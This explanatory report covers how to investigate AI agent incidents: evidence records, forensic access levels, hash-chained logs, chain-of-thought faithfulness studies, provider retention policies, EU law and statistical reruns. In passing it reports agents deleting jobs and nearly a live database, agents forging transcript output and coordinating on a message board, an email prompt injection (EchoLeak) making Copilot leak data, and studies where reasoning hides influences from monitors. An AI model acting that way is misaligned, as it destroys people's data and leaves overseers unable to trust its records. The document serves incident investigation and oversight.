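Staff who receive an alert learn that something may have gone wrong, but seldom why. To find out why, they need records, which Anthropic lacked for the agent that deleted jobs on its computing cluster.

### Which record reveals which cause

Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's failure as the result of a chain of causes, which they sort into three groups. System factors, such as the agent's training, scaffolding and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), stay the same wherever people use the agent. Contextual factors are specific to the case, such as a vague request, excessive access to a tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are mistakes visible in the run itself, when the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a bad choice or carries out a sound one badly. The word "cognitive" does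 not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

Suppose a coding agent has to add subscription payments to a website. It might overlook existing payment code, or fail to understand that subscribers must be billed every month. It might decide to collect card numbers in its own form when the payment company offers a safer one. Or it might make the right decisions but leave out error handling.

The cognitive error is the step closest to the harm, but something earlier may have caused it. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The cause was a change to the system prompt. A transcript of one conversation would have shown the strange remark but not the change, which investigators could find only in a record of changes to the prompt.

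The table below adapts the framework's list of records.

| Record | A cause it could reveal | Type of factor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and scaffolding versions, with change logs | A recent update introduced the fault | System |
| System prompt | The developer's instructions encouraged the action | System |
| Scaffolding logs | A filter missed a malicious instruction | System |
| User's request | The request was vague or conflicted with the system prompt | Contextual |
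| Retrieved content, such as web pages and emails | The agent read false information or hidden instructions | Contextual |
| Permissions, and how the agent obtained them | The agent had more access than the task needed | Contextual |
| Tool calls, results and errors | A tool failed, or the agent ignored its error message | Contextual or cognitive |
| Chain of thought and outputs | The agent misread its instructions | Any |

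Investigators also need the sampling settings, which control how much chance affects each word the model produces, mainly so they can rerun the event. The framework's list has no separate entry for human approvals, but a near-miss investigation needs records of them because the approval step may be the barrier that prevented harm.

Even a full change log may not be enough to identify the cause. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI knew what it had changed but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem.

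Researchers found that EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, let an email with hidden instructions make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public advisories describe what happened. But without the logs, outsiders cannot tell from these whether Copilot misclassified the instructions as the user's own or classified them correctly as foreign and followed them anyway. This makes it hard to judge whether the fix is adequate.

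### What investigators can establish with different access

Investigators rarely get every record on the list. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a process model in which access determines what investigators can do in each of four phases: collecting, preserving, analysing and reporting on evidence. The paper illustrates the model with an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction.

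| Access | Investigator in the example | What they can examine | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ("white-box") | The company that supplies the model | Weights, training data and the deployed system | Poisoned training examples probably caused the steering (high confidence) |
| Partial ("grey-box") | The financial firm | Logs, prompts, stored documents and tool calls, but not the model's internals | The stored documents alone do not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured (medium confidence) |
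| None ("black-box") | A regulator | Inputs, outputs and whatever others hand over | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its source could be the model or its inputs (low confidence) |

Partial access is the most common kind. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, could read transcripts but could not question the main model.

The confidence levels are the paper's own illustration, and nobody has yet tested the process on a body of real investigations. Even full access does not guarantee an answer, because methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples are approximate in large models. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the methods' results as indicators, not proof. They also tell investigators to consider the possibility that a normally working model produced the harmful output without any attack.

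This ranking is for explaining why the model acted. For a near miss, investigators must also find out what stopped the event, and that evidence is usually in the logs of the organisation using the agent. For example, if a hospital administrator cancelled a command, the model's supplier could not learn this from the model's weights.

Some of the evidence also disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it by how long it lasts. The shortest-lived is the working memory of the AI chips, which may be overwritten within a single request. The assembled input, which is the exact text the model received, comes next and is usually lost unless the software saved it at the time. Weights and training data last longest, but normally only the model's supplier has them. The organisation that suffers the harm therefore tends to have access to the evidence that disappears first. Near misses make this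 worse, because without visible damage people may not start collecting evidence until days later.

### Protecting records from error and tampering

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to delete an old test copy of its patient database. At 02:14 the agent instead sends the database software a command to delete the live database. The software schedules the database to be permanently erased ten minutes later, and an administrator cancels the erasure with 39 seconds left.

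The first precaution is to store the log where the agent cannot change it. An agent with administrator rights on the computer that stores its log could alter the entries. The scaffolding and the database should each send every entry immediately to a separate server on which the agent has no account. That server should accept new entries but not allow changes to old ones.

The computers also need synchronised clocks. If the agent's computer runs two minutes fast, its log puts the deletion request at 02:16, while the database's log shows that the erasure was scheduled at 02:14. Somebody comparing the logs could conclude that the agent wasn't responsible. Regular checks against a common time source prevent this, and a record of each clock's error lets investigators correct the times afterwards.

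A chain of hashes exposes later edits. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one. Each entry in the chain includes the previous entry's fingerprint, and its own fingerprint is computed from the whole entry, so an edited entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one.

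| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:09 Agent requests deletion of patient database | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:14:10 Database schedules erasure for 02:24:10 | 7c1e | b902 |
| 3 | 02:23:31 Administrator cancels erasure | b902 | 4d6a |

Suppose someone at the hospital wants the event to look less alarming and changes the erasure time in entry 2 to 03:14:10, so that the administrator seems to have had 50 minutes to spare. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now e833, but entry 3 still contains b902, and the mismatch exposes the edit. The forger could change b902 to e833 in entry 3, but then the fingerprint of entry 3 would no longer be 4d6a.

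This exposes the forgery only if someone outside the hospital, such as an auditor, already has a copy of 4d6a. Otherwise the forger can recalculate the whole chain, and it will look consistent. The outside copy also shows whether anyone has removed entries from the end.

Another problem is proving which model was running. A supplier can update a model without telling its customers, so a test the following week may run on a different model. The missing safeguard is what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved data that produced it. For instance, a supplier might sign a statement containing the fingerprint of the weights each time the model responds. Without attestation, the hospital can record only the version name that the supplier reports, and has to trust that it is correct.

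Investigators need a chain of custody, which is a list of everyone who has held or copied each piece of evidence and when. They take a fingerprint of each file when they collect it and check the file against that fingerprint at every handover. Data that keeps changing, such as the documents an agent searches, needs a dated copy.

None of these methods can recover information that was never logged. For example, if the scaffolding did not save a page that the agent read before its mistake, a fingerprint cannot restore it. Numbering the entries can show that one is missing, but not what it contained.

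A hash chain cannot prove that an entry was true when it was written. Wijk and colleagues found forged output in the Hugging Face transcripts, and a hash chain would have preserved it if the forgery came before the logging. The best check is a second record from a system the agent does not control. If the agent's transcript shows a harmless command and the database's log shows a deletion, investigators know that at least one of them is wrong.

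### Whether stated reasoning explains an action

The hospital's transcript might contain a chain of thought in which the agent concludes that it has found the test copy and can safely delete it. If that was the reason it acted, the event was a case of mistaken identity. But the transcript could record this reasoning accurately even if something else caused the event.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to show how it reached its answer. The model may have settled on the answer before writing the reasoning, which then only justifies it. Writing the text may help the model compute the answer, even though the words do not describe that computation. The real reasoning may also be hidden in the choice and order of words.

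Investigators also have to know which text they are reading. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the model's internal activity from the raw chain of thought, a supplier's summary of it and an explanation written for users. A summary can leave out hesitation and changes of mind, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was.

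In their own experiments, from November 2026, Li and colleagues found that a reader can misjudge a model's reasoning even with good material. They gave a panel of three AI judges computer code, a model's reasoning about its security, the model's answer and the correct answer. For the main model, the panel graded 42% of the analyses correctly, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human experts agreed with each other much more than with the panel. Investigators who use AI to read thousands of transcripts therefore risk accepting an explanation because it sounds plausible.

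In an experiment from October, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, they describe asking models to diagnose thyroid disease, then removing one fact about the patient and asking again. For many of the comparisons, they sampled at least a thousand answers.

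Suppose a model gets the diagnosis right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it does not. At least 10 of every 50 correct answers then depended on that fact, a share of

(50 − 40) / 50 = 20%.

In the real experiment, the minimum share averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine", a thyroid hormone. The models almost never presented either as an influence in their reasoning. They could not have chosen the diagnosis before reasoning, because the analysis included only cases that a model made to answer without reasoning diagnosed correctly less than 1% of the time.

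Bürger and colleagues tested relatively small models, of at most 31 billion parameters, on harmless tasks. Their method shows that at least 10 of the 50 correct answers depended on the patient's sex, but not which ones. An investigator with only one event to explain therefore couldn't use it to determine what caused that response.

Large models have this problem too. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. In a few tests, though, changing the task changed Astra's answers, while its reasoning contained a justification that appeared independent of the change.

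Detection also depends heavily on how the influence reaches the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models an irrelevant detail, such as a remark that people had criticised an airline's labour practices. When the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it was doing so, an AI monitor reading the reasoning detected 60% to 94% of the resulting changes in behaviour. When the same detail appeared as a casual aside, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four types of task and by 11 in a third. The monitor had the exact detail to look for, which an investigator usually would not. For the Claude models in the study, it could read only summaries of the reasoning.

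Most of these tests planted a clue, so they might exaggerate how often reasoning misleads in normal use. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found cases without planted clues in which the reasoning left out important parts of a decision. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The model's step-by-step reasoning usually stayed much the same, and only the final reason it gave changed. The best-known figure comes from a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models that relied on a hint disclosed it less than 20% of the time, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts.

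Other evidence suggests that a model's explanations can be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked AI models to predict how another model would behave, with and without that model's explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. Bürger and colleagues' results show that this need doesn't guarantee faithfulness, but it does help. When Duzan and Stickland split a clue into a chain of facts that the model had to connect, detection in one type of task rose from 12% to 51%.

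Defenders of monitoring reply that a chain of thought can help with detection even if it isn't a complete explanation. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read it did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Davies and Bearman caution that this safeguard works only while the reasoning remains readable and informative.

The reply is right about detection, because a monitor needs only some sign of trouble somewhere in the run, and staff can check whether it was a false alarm. But to explain an event, the reasoning has to be accurate about one particular action.

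Some statements in an agent's written reasoning are stronger evidence than others. If an agent writes out a plan to delete the live database and then carries it out step by step, the plan very probably influenced what it did. A statement that it believed it was deleting the test copy is weaker evidence, because a model justifying a decision it had already made could write the same thing. Investigators should check whether anything the agent had read could have led to that mistaken belief. Reasoning that mentions no harmful aim is weak evidence that the agent had none.

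### The smallest set of records for the hospital case

Six records would be enough to reconstruct the hospital's near miss. The table gives the reason for keeping each one.

| Record | What investigators could not establish without it |
|---|---|
| The model's full input just before the request, and its output | Whether someone told the agent to delete the live database, or something it had read misled it |
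| Exact model and scaffolding versions, with sampling settings | Which system made the mistake, and what to test |
| The database's own log | Whether the request arrived, and whether any data was erased |
| The agent's permissions and the deletion settings at 02:14 | Whether the erasure would have gone through at 02:24 |
| The cancellation record, with any alert that prompted it | Whether a barrier worked or the hospital was lucky |
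| The state of the backups at 02:14, confirmed by a test restoration | Whether the hospital would have lost patient records or only some hours of service |

The full input is the most valuable of these, because it contains the system prompt, the user's request and whatever the agent had retrieved. If, for example, it includes a page from the hospital's internal guide that wrongly labels the live database as the test copy, the main cause is contextual, and the hospital can correct the page without help from the model's supplier. If every document labelled the databases correctly, the agent misread or ignored them, and the hospital may need the supplier to find out why.

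The cancellation record can change an investigation's conclusion about the hospital's safeguards. The database's log would look the same whether the administrator responded to an automatic alert or happened to be logged in for another reason and noticed the countdown. In the first case, the administrator was part of a safeguard that worked, although slowly, while in the second, luck saved the database.

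The list leaves out the chain of thought, which is worth keeping for leads but is not needed to reconstruct the event. It also leaves out the weights and training data, which matter only if the other records point to a fault in the model. If the agent had done more beforehand, such as deleting the backups at 01:50 or giving itself the permission it used, investigators would also need the whole transcript from that point on.

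## Whether present deployments keep the evidence

The full text the model received is the most valuable of the hospital's six records. Whether anyone still has it a month later depends mainly on how the hospital bought and set up its agent. The table compares the main ways people use AI models as of late 2026.

| Deployment | What someone records | Who holds it | For how long | Full chain of thought |
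|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Chats and files | The provider | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; 18 months by default for Gemini | Not specified |
| Programming interface, standard terms | Prompts and responses | The provider, and the customer if it keeps logs | Usually up to 30 days; 55 for Gemini | Not specified |
| Zero-retention contract | Safety scores and flagged content | The customer, if it keeps logs | As the customer decides; up to 2 years for content that Anthropic flags | Not kept by the provider |
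| Coding agent on the user's machine | Transcripts, commands and files | The user, and sometimes an employer or the provider | As the user decides; 6 years by default for some business copies | Often only a summary |
| Open-weight model | Whatever the operator logs | The operator | As the operator decides | Available if the operator saves it |
| Developer's internal research | Transcripts and monitoring records, with gaps | The developer | No public rule | Often kept |
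| Military or classified use | Not public | Probably the government or a contractor | Not public | Not public |

Investigators need a minimum retention period, but most of the periods that providers publish are maximums. A company that promises to delete prompts within 30 days has not promised to keep them for any length of time.

### Chatbots and programming interfaces

ChatGPT users largely control their own records. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, a saved chat remains until the user deletes it or an employer's policy removes it. OpenAI then normally erases it within 30 days, and support staff cannot restore it. The company may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days.

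Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day limit after deletion for Claude's consumer plans. If users allow training on their chats, Anthropic may also keep de-identified copies for up to five years, but it would be hard to find one person's conversation among them. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. These arrangements preserve evidence well when the user wants an investigation, but a user with something to hide can delete the conversation.

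Businesses usually build their agents on a programming interface (API), through which their software sends requests to the model. As of November 2026, OpenAI kept logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and these could include prompts and responses. It also stored data that some features needed. The Responses interface kept each response for at least 30 days by default, the Conversations interface kept data until the customer deleted it, and audio transcription kept no content. Two agents built on the same model can therefore leave very different records, depending on which features the programmer used.

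Anthropic describes its retention of API data in two ways. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, it commits to deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days. In *API and data retention*, as of December 4, 2026, it says it doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, which require 30-day retention. Both can be true, because immediate deletion also meets the 30-day limit. But a hospital that read only the first might wrongly expect Anthropic to have a copy.

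Google keeps prompts, added context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days, according to the February 2026 version of its *Abuse monitoring*. Developers can also keep their own logs. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, this logging is on by default for one of the API's two main interfaces, and for the other in projects created since October 26, 2026. Turning logging on by default in new projects may preserve more evidence than a longer retention period would, since many developers never change the default.

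Investigators also have to know which company to ask. Anthropic handles the data when a customer uses Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service, but the cloud company handles it when the customer uses Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service.

OpenAI and Anthropic say they store prompts and responses or outputs, but do not specify whether this includes the full chain of thought. Customers often cannot record it themselves. Duzan and Stickland, for example, could obtain only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning.

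### Contracts with zero retention

Hospitals, banks and law firms often cannot let a supplier store their clients' data. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider processes each request and then keeps neither the prompt nor the response. OpenAI and Anthropic offer such contracts to customers they approve. Even under these contracts, Anthropic may keep flagged sessions for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that its filters identify as possible child sexual abuse material. Otherwise, a transcript exists only if the customer saves one.

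Anthropic restricted these contracts on June 9, 2026. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers of its most capable models had to accept 30 days' retention on every platform. The company argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For instance, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

Many customers in regulated industries found the 30-day rule hard to accept. On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system for detecting misuse across requests while still offering zero retention, which Axios contrasted with Anthropic's rule in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September, Anthropic announced a similar system and allowed eligible customers to use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until it was ready. This ended the 30-day rule for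 those customers after about three months.

### Agents and models that run elsewhere

A coding agent usually works on a programmer's own computer, so the best record of its actions is there too. When Claude operates a computer through Anthropic's API, for example, the customer's system captures and stores the screenshots. The programmer can delete such records, as can an agent with the programmer's permissions.

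Some businesses can retrieve a second copy of the records of their employees' AI use through the provider's compliance service. Anthropic's service stores transcripts of local Claude Code sessions for six years by default, but doesn't capture sessions under zero retention. OpenAI's compliance platform for ChatGPT Enterprise keeps logs for only 30 days, so a business that wants them for longer has to download them continuously. If it starts only after an accident, it will have lost any logs more than 30 days old.

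The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without sending the developer any data. A careful operator can keep better evidence than most customers of OpenAI or Anthropic, including the raw chain of thought and an exact copy of the model. But if the operator is careless or malicious, there may be no records at all, since the developer has none. If the operator rents the model from a hosting company, what is kept depends on the host's retention policy.

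### Research labs and armed forces

AI companies have the fullest records of their own experiments. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read the agents' chains of thought, and in August 2026 Anthropic still had transcripts of a break-in from January. But the companies' published retention policies cover customers' data, not internal research, so how much evidence survives depends on each company's habits. Anthropic, for example, had not logged which employee's agent deleted jobs on its cluster.

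Very little is publicly known about the records kept of military AI use. In the case of the false report about a Chinese ship, outsiders do not know whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government tool, so they can't tell whose retention rules applied. If the tool ran on a classified network with no connection to its supplier, the government would have the only copy of the conversation.

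### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, under Articles 19 and 26 respectively, though other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

The duties cover only high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, credit assessment, critical infrastructure safety or medical devices. General chatbots and coding agents are normally outside this category. The agent that nearly deleted the patient database would probably be outside it too, because it was doing routine computer maintenance, even though it worked in a hospital. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and research on systems before they reach the market.

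These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Even then, a company might meet the requirement without keeping transcripts. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. A company with a hiring system could argue that a log of times, scores and error messages is enough. Investigators would then know that the system rejected an applicant, but not what text led to the rejection.

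The phrase "under their control" also limits which logs must be kept. If a company builds a high-risk system on another firm's model under a zero-retention contract, the model's supplier keeps no log of the exchanges, so the company would have to record them itself.

### Standards and what companies disclose

A technical standard could specify what a useful log contains. The standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting one for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Many programmers use OpenTelemetry, an open format for the records that software produces as it runs. In December 2026, Anthropic offered a test version of exports in this format. A shared format makes it easier to combine an agent's log with a database's log, but it does not require anyone to save the agent's full input.

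There is also no standard procedure for providers to disclose evidence to outside investigators, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out. An outsider who knows a transcript exists may still have to negotiate for it, as the investigators at OpenAI did.

Developers publish little about their logs. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of 11 companies, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs, and the other five made only vague or high-level commitments. About half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA described ways to trace outputs or monitor systems after customers deployed the models. Many of the frameworks mentioned logs of some kind, but the comparison did not cover how long companies keep them.

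This comparison covers what developers disclose, which may differ from what they do. For example, Sidhu and colleagues found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, yet the company's retention policies describe automated systems that flag users' chats. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 agents, found that most developers share little information about safety. An organisation choosing an agent therefore cannot easily tell from public documents whether anyone could investigate a failure.

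### The order to keep every chat

In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve user conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence in the New York Times's lawsuit over OpenAI's use of its articles. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without a zero-retention contract.

Users were angry to learn that the chats they had deleted still existed. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported that one complaint had drawn more than a million views. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) called the demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to users. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

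OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025. In October, it said it would continue to store limited data it had collected from April to September, because the newspaper still demanded it. This data excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

The order showed that OpenAI could suspend deletion across a huge service. But it covered the private conversations of people with no connection to the dispute, and it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and customers with zero-retention contracts. A similar order after a near miss at a bank or hospital might therefore preserve millions of irrelevant chats without preserving the relevant one.

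### Ways to keep evidence with less intrusion

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a short default period and extending that period if the logs are needed for an investigation. They also suggest longer periods for agents that can do more damage, such as those that make purchases or help with financial decisions. The short default protects most people's privacy because most conversations are soon deleted.

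Such a hold works only if someone notices the event before the deletion date. Anthropic discovered at least two of the break-ins in its own tests months after they happened, and automatic deletion after 30 days would have erased the transcripts. Events that people notice late also tend to be the ones monitors missed, so short retention destroys the records from which a company could learn the most about its monitoring.

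A chain of events can last longer than the retention period, so early records may be deleted even if people notice the end of the chain quickly. OpenAI's agents began using their message board on May 12, and the company linked them to the Hugging Face attack on July 20. If OpenAI had been deleting everything older than 30 days, it would have lost the records of the first 39 days, from May 12 through June 19.

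Automatic flags are a poor trigger for a hold, because providers designed them mainly to catch misuse. The employee who asked the hospital's agent to delete a test database broke no rule, so a misuse classifier would be unlikely to flag the session. Someone at the hospital would have to realise what had nearly happened and save the transcript before it was deleted.

Sealed storage keeps the content for longer but limits who can read it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes leaving the content on the customer's own systems, or storing it at OpenAI under encryption keys the customer controls. Software then looks for dangerous patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the details and can choose to share them. The patterns include an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to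 stop, so this system might flag some near misses that a search for misuse would not.

Anthropic's alternative also lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and sends them alerts. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the design, including every US bank that regulators consider systemically important.

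Investigators may need records from a customer who is responsible for the near miss. A bank that gave its agent too much access could withhold or delete the transcript, or destroy the encryption key. The provider could not then find out whether its model was also at fault. Sealed storage would need a minimum retention period and a rule about who can require the customer to open the records.

The least intrusive option is to keep only metadata, such as the time of a request, the model's version and the safety classifier's score. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under its zero-retention contracts. For its consumer plans, it keeps the scores of flagged chats for up to seven years but the chats themselves for only two.

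Metadata can show that a request occurred and whether a monitor reacted, but seldom why the agent acted as it did. In the hospital case, it would show a request at 02:14, but not the page in the internal guide that had labelled the live database as a test copy. Metadata can also compromise privacy, since a record of when someone used a medical chatbot can suggest that they were ill. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that attackers can sometimes identify people in data even after a company has removed the names.

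For agents that can delete data, move money or control equipment, the best compromise is probably for the customer to keep complete transcripts for at least six months and for the provider to keep a fingerprint of each one. The fingerprints would expose any later edit or deletion without requiring the provider to store the content.

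## Replaying events to test what would have happened

With a complete transcript and a copy of the database as it stood at 02:14, the hospital's investigators could rerun the event in three ways, each suited to a different question.

| Experiment | What the investigators do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Send the recorded commands to a copy of the database | Whether the record is accurate |
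| Repeated runs | Give the agent its recorded input hundreds of times and let it carry on | How often it asks to delete the live database |
| Replay with one change | Do the same, but with the mistake in the internal guide corrected | How much the mistaken page mattered |

Investigators can replay events exactly without the AI model. They restore the starting state, carry out each recorded command and compare the result with the record. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) did this in a simulated back office of an online shop. Their software had to reproduce every recorded result byte for byte before they changed anything. A mismatch may reveal a false entry, like those that agents wrote into the Hugging Face transcripts, or the investigators may simply have restored the starting state incorrectly.

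In the other two experiments, the model chooses its actions again and may do something worse than it did the first time, so investigators need a simulated environment. For the hospital, this could be a copy of the database on a closed network, with stand-ins for the email system and the internal guide.

They also have to choose where to restart. Restarting before the agent reads the mistaken page shows them how often the whole event would arise, while restarting just after its request to delete the database shows them how the event might have continued. The choice can change the answer a lot. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at the agent's first irreversible action, the agent recovered 3.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% from steps chosen at random. Part of the gap arose because they had kept only failed runs in which the agent rarely recovered from the first irreversible action.

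### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

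In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test on a large open-weight model. Researchers sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

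The differences begin with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

The answer an AI system gives one user depends partly on how busy the server is. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and everything after that token can then change too.

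Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, the faster of two versions took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds normally. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

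These fixes make reruns match one another, but not necessarily the original event. If the hospital's agent ran on an ordinary server, it may have given one of the 80 answers, and the repeatable version may give another. Failing to reproduce the agent's exact words is therefore not evidence that somebody altered the transcript. Most agents also run with random sampling on, so a single rerun shows very little.

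### How many reruns are enough

Reruns measure common behaviour well. If the hospital's agent asks to delete the live database in 120 of 300 reruns, it makes this mistake about 40% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 34% to 46%.

Rare behaviour is much harder to measure, and the limit of about 3/*n* for samples of transcripts applies to reruns too. Suppose the investigators want to know how often the agent would also have deleted the backups, which would have turned some hours of lost service into a permanent loss of patient records. They run it 300 times and it never does. If the true probability is *p*, the chance of 300 reruns without a deletion is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

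(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The true probability may be far lower, or zero, but the reruns cannot show that. A 1% chance of losing every patient record, each time an agent confuses two databases, would be far too high for any hospital to accept. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, the investigators would need

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 299,572 reruns,

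again without a single deletion of the backups.

| Reruns, none of them harmful | 95% upper bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 299,572 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

At ten minutes each, that many reruns would take about 50,000 hours, or three weeks with 100 copies of the agent running at once. An AI company could do this for a serious event, though a hospital probably couldn't. If the agent deleted the backups even once in those reruns, the bound would rise to about 1.6 in 100,000.

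The bound accounts only for random variation between reruns, not for errors in the simulation. If the simulated backup server refuses a command that the real one would have accepted, the precise estimate from 300,000 harmless reruns applies to the simulated server and may be wrong for the real one.

### Changing one thing at a time

To test whether the mistaken page caused the agent's request, investigators correct the page, change nothing else, rerun the event and compare the results with unchanged reruns. Suppose the agent asks to delete the live database in 30 of 100 unchanged reruns and 10 of 100 reruns with the corrected page. The correction lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 31 points.

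The unchanged reruns are necessary because an agent sometimes does better on a second try by chance. Canale and Soulis call these reruns a placebo. The researchers asked AI models to read a failed run, choose one step and propose a single replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action. In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer an incorrect email about compensation. All five continuations from a corrected email succeeded, compared with one of the five from the original. Another model proposed changing a refund one step earlier. None of the continuations from the changed refund succeeded, compared with three of the five from the original, so the change apparently made things worse.

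Five continuations are enough when researchers average over 62 failed runs, as Canale and Soulis did, but when they replay a single event only five times, the result depends far too much on chance.

Keeping the change small also helps. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on how agents manage the information in front of them, warns that the results of rerunning a whole task are hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method holds all earlier steps fixed, edits what the model sees at one decision and compares the choices the model then makes.

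Investigators can substitute another model in the same way. If five other models given the same input also generate a request to delete the live database, the page probably contributed more than any peculiarity of this model. If none of them does, the hospital has good reason to question its supplier.

The most important change when replaying a near miss is to remove the barrier, which here was the administrator cancelling the erasure. The database's settings already show that the erasure would go through if nobody cancelled it. The reruns show how often the agent would have noticed its own mistake and cancelled the erasure itself. If it does so in 290 of 300 reruns, the administrator was probably not the only thing protecting the records.

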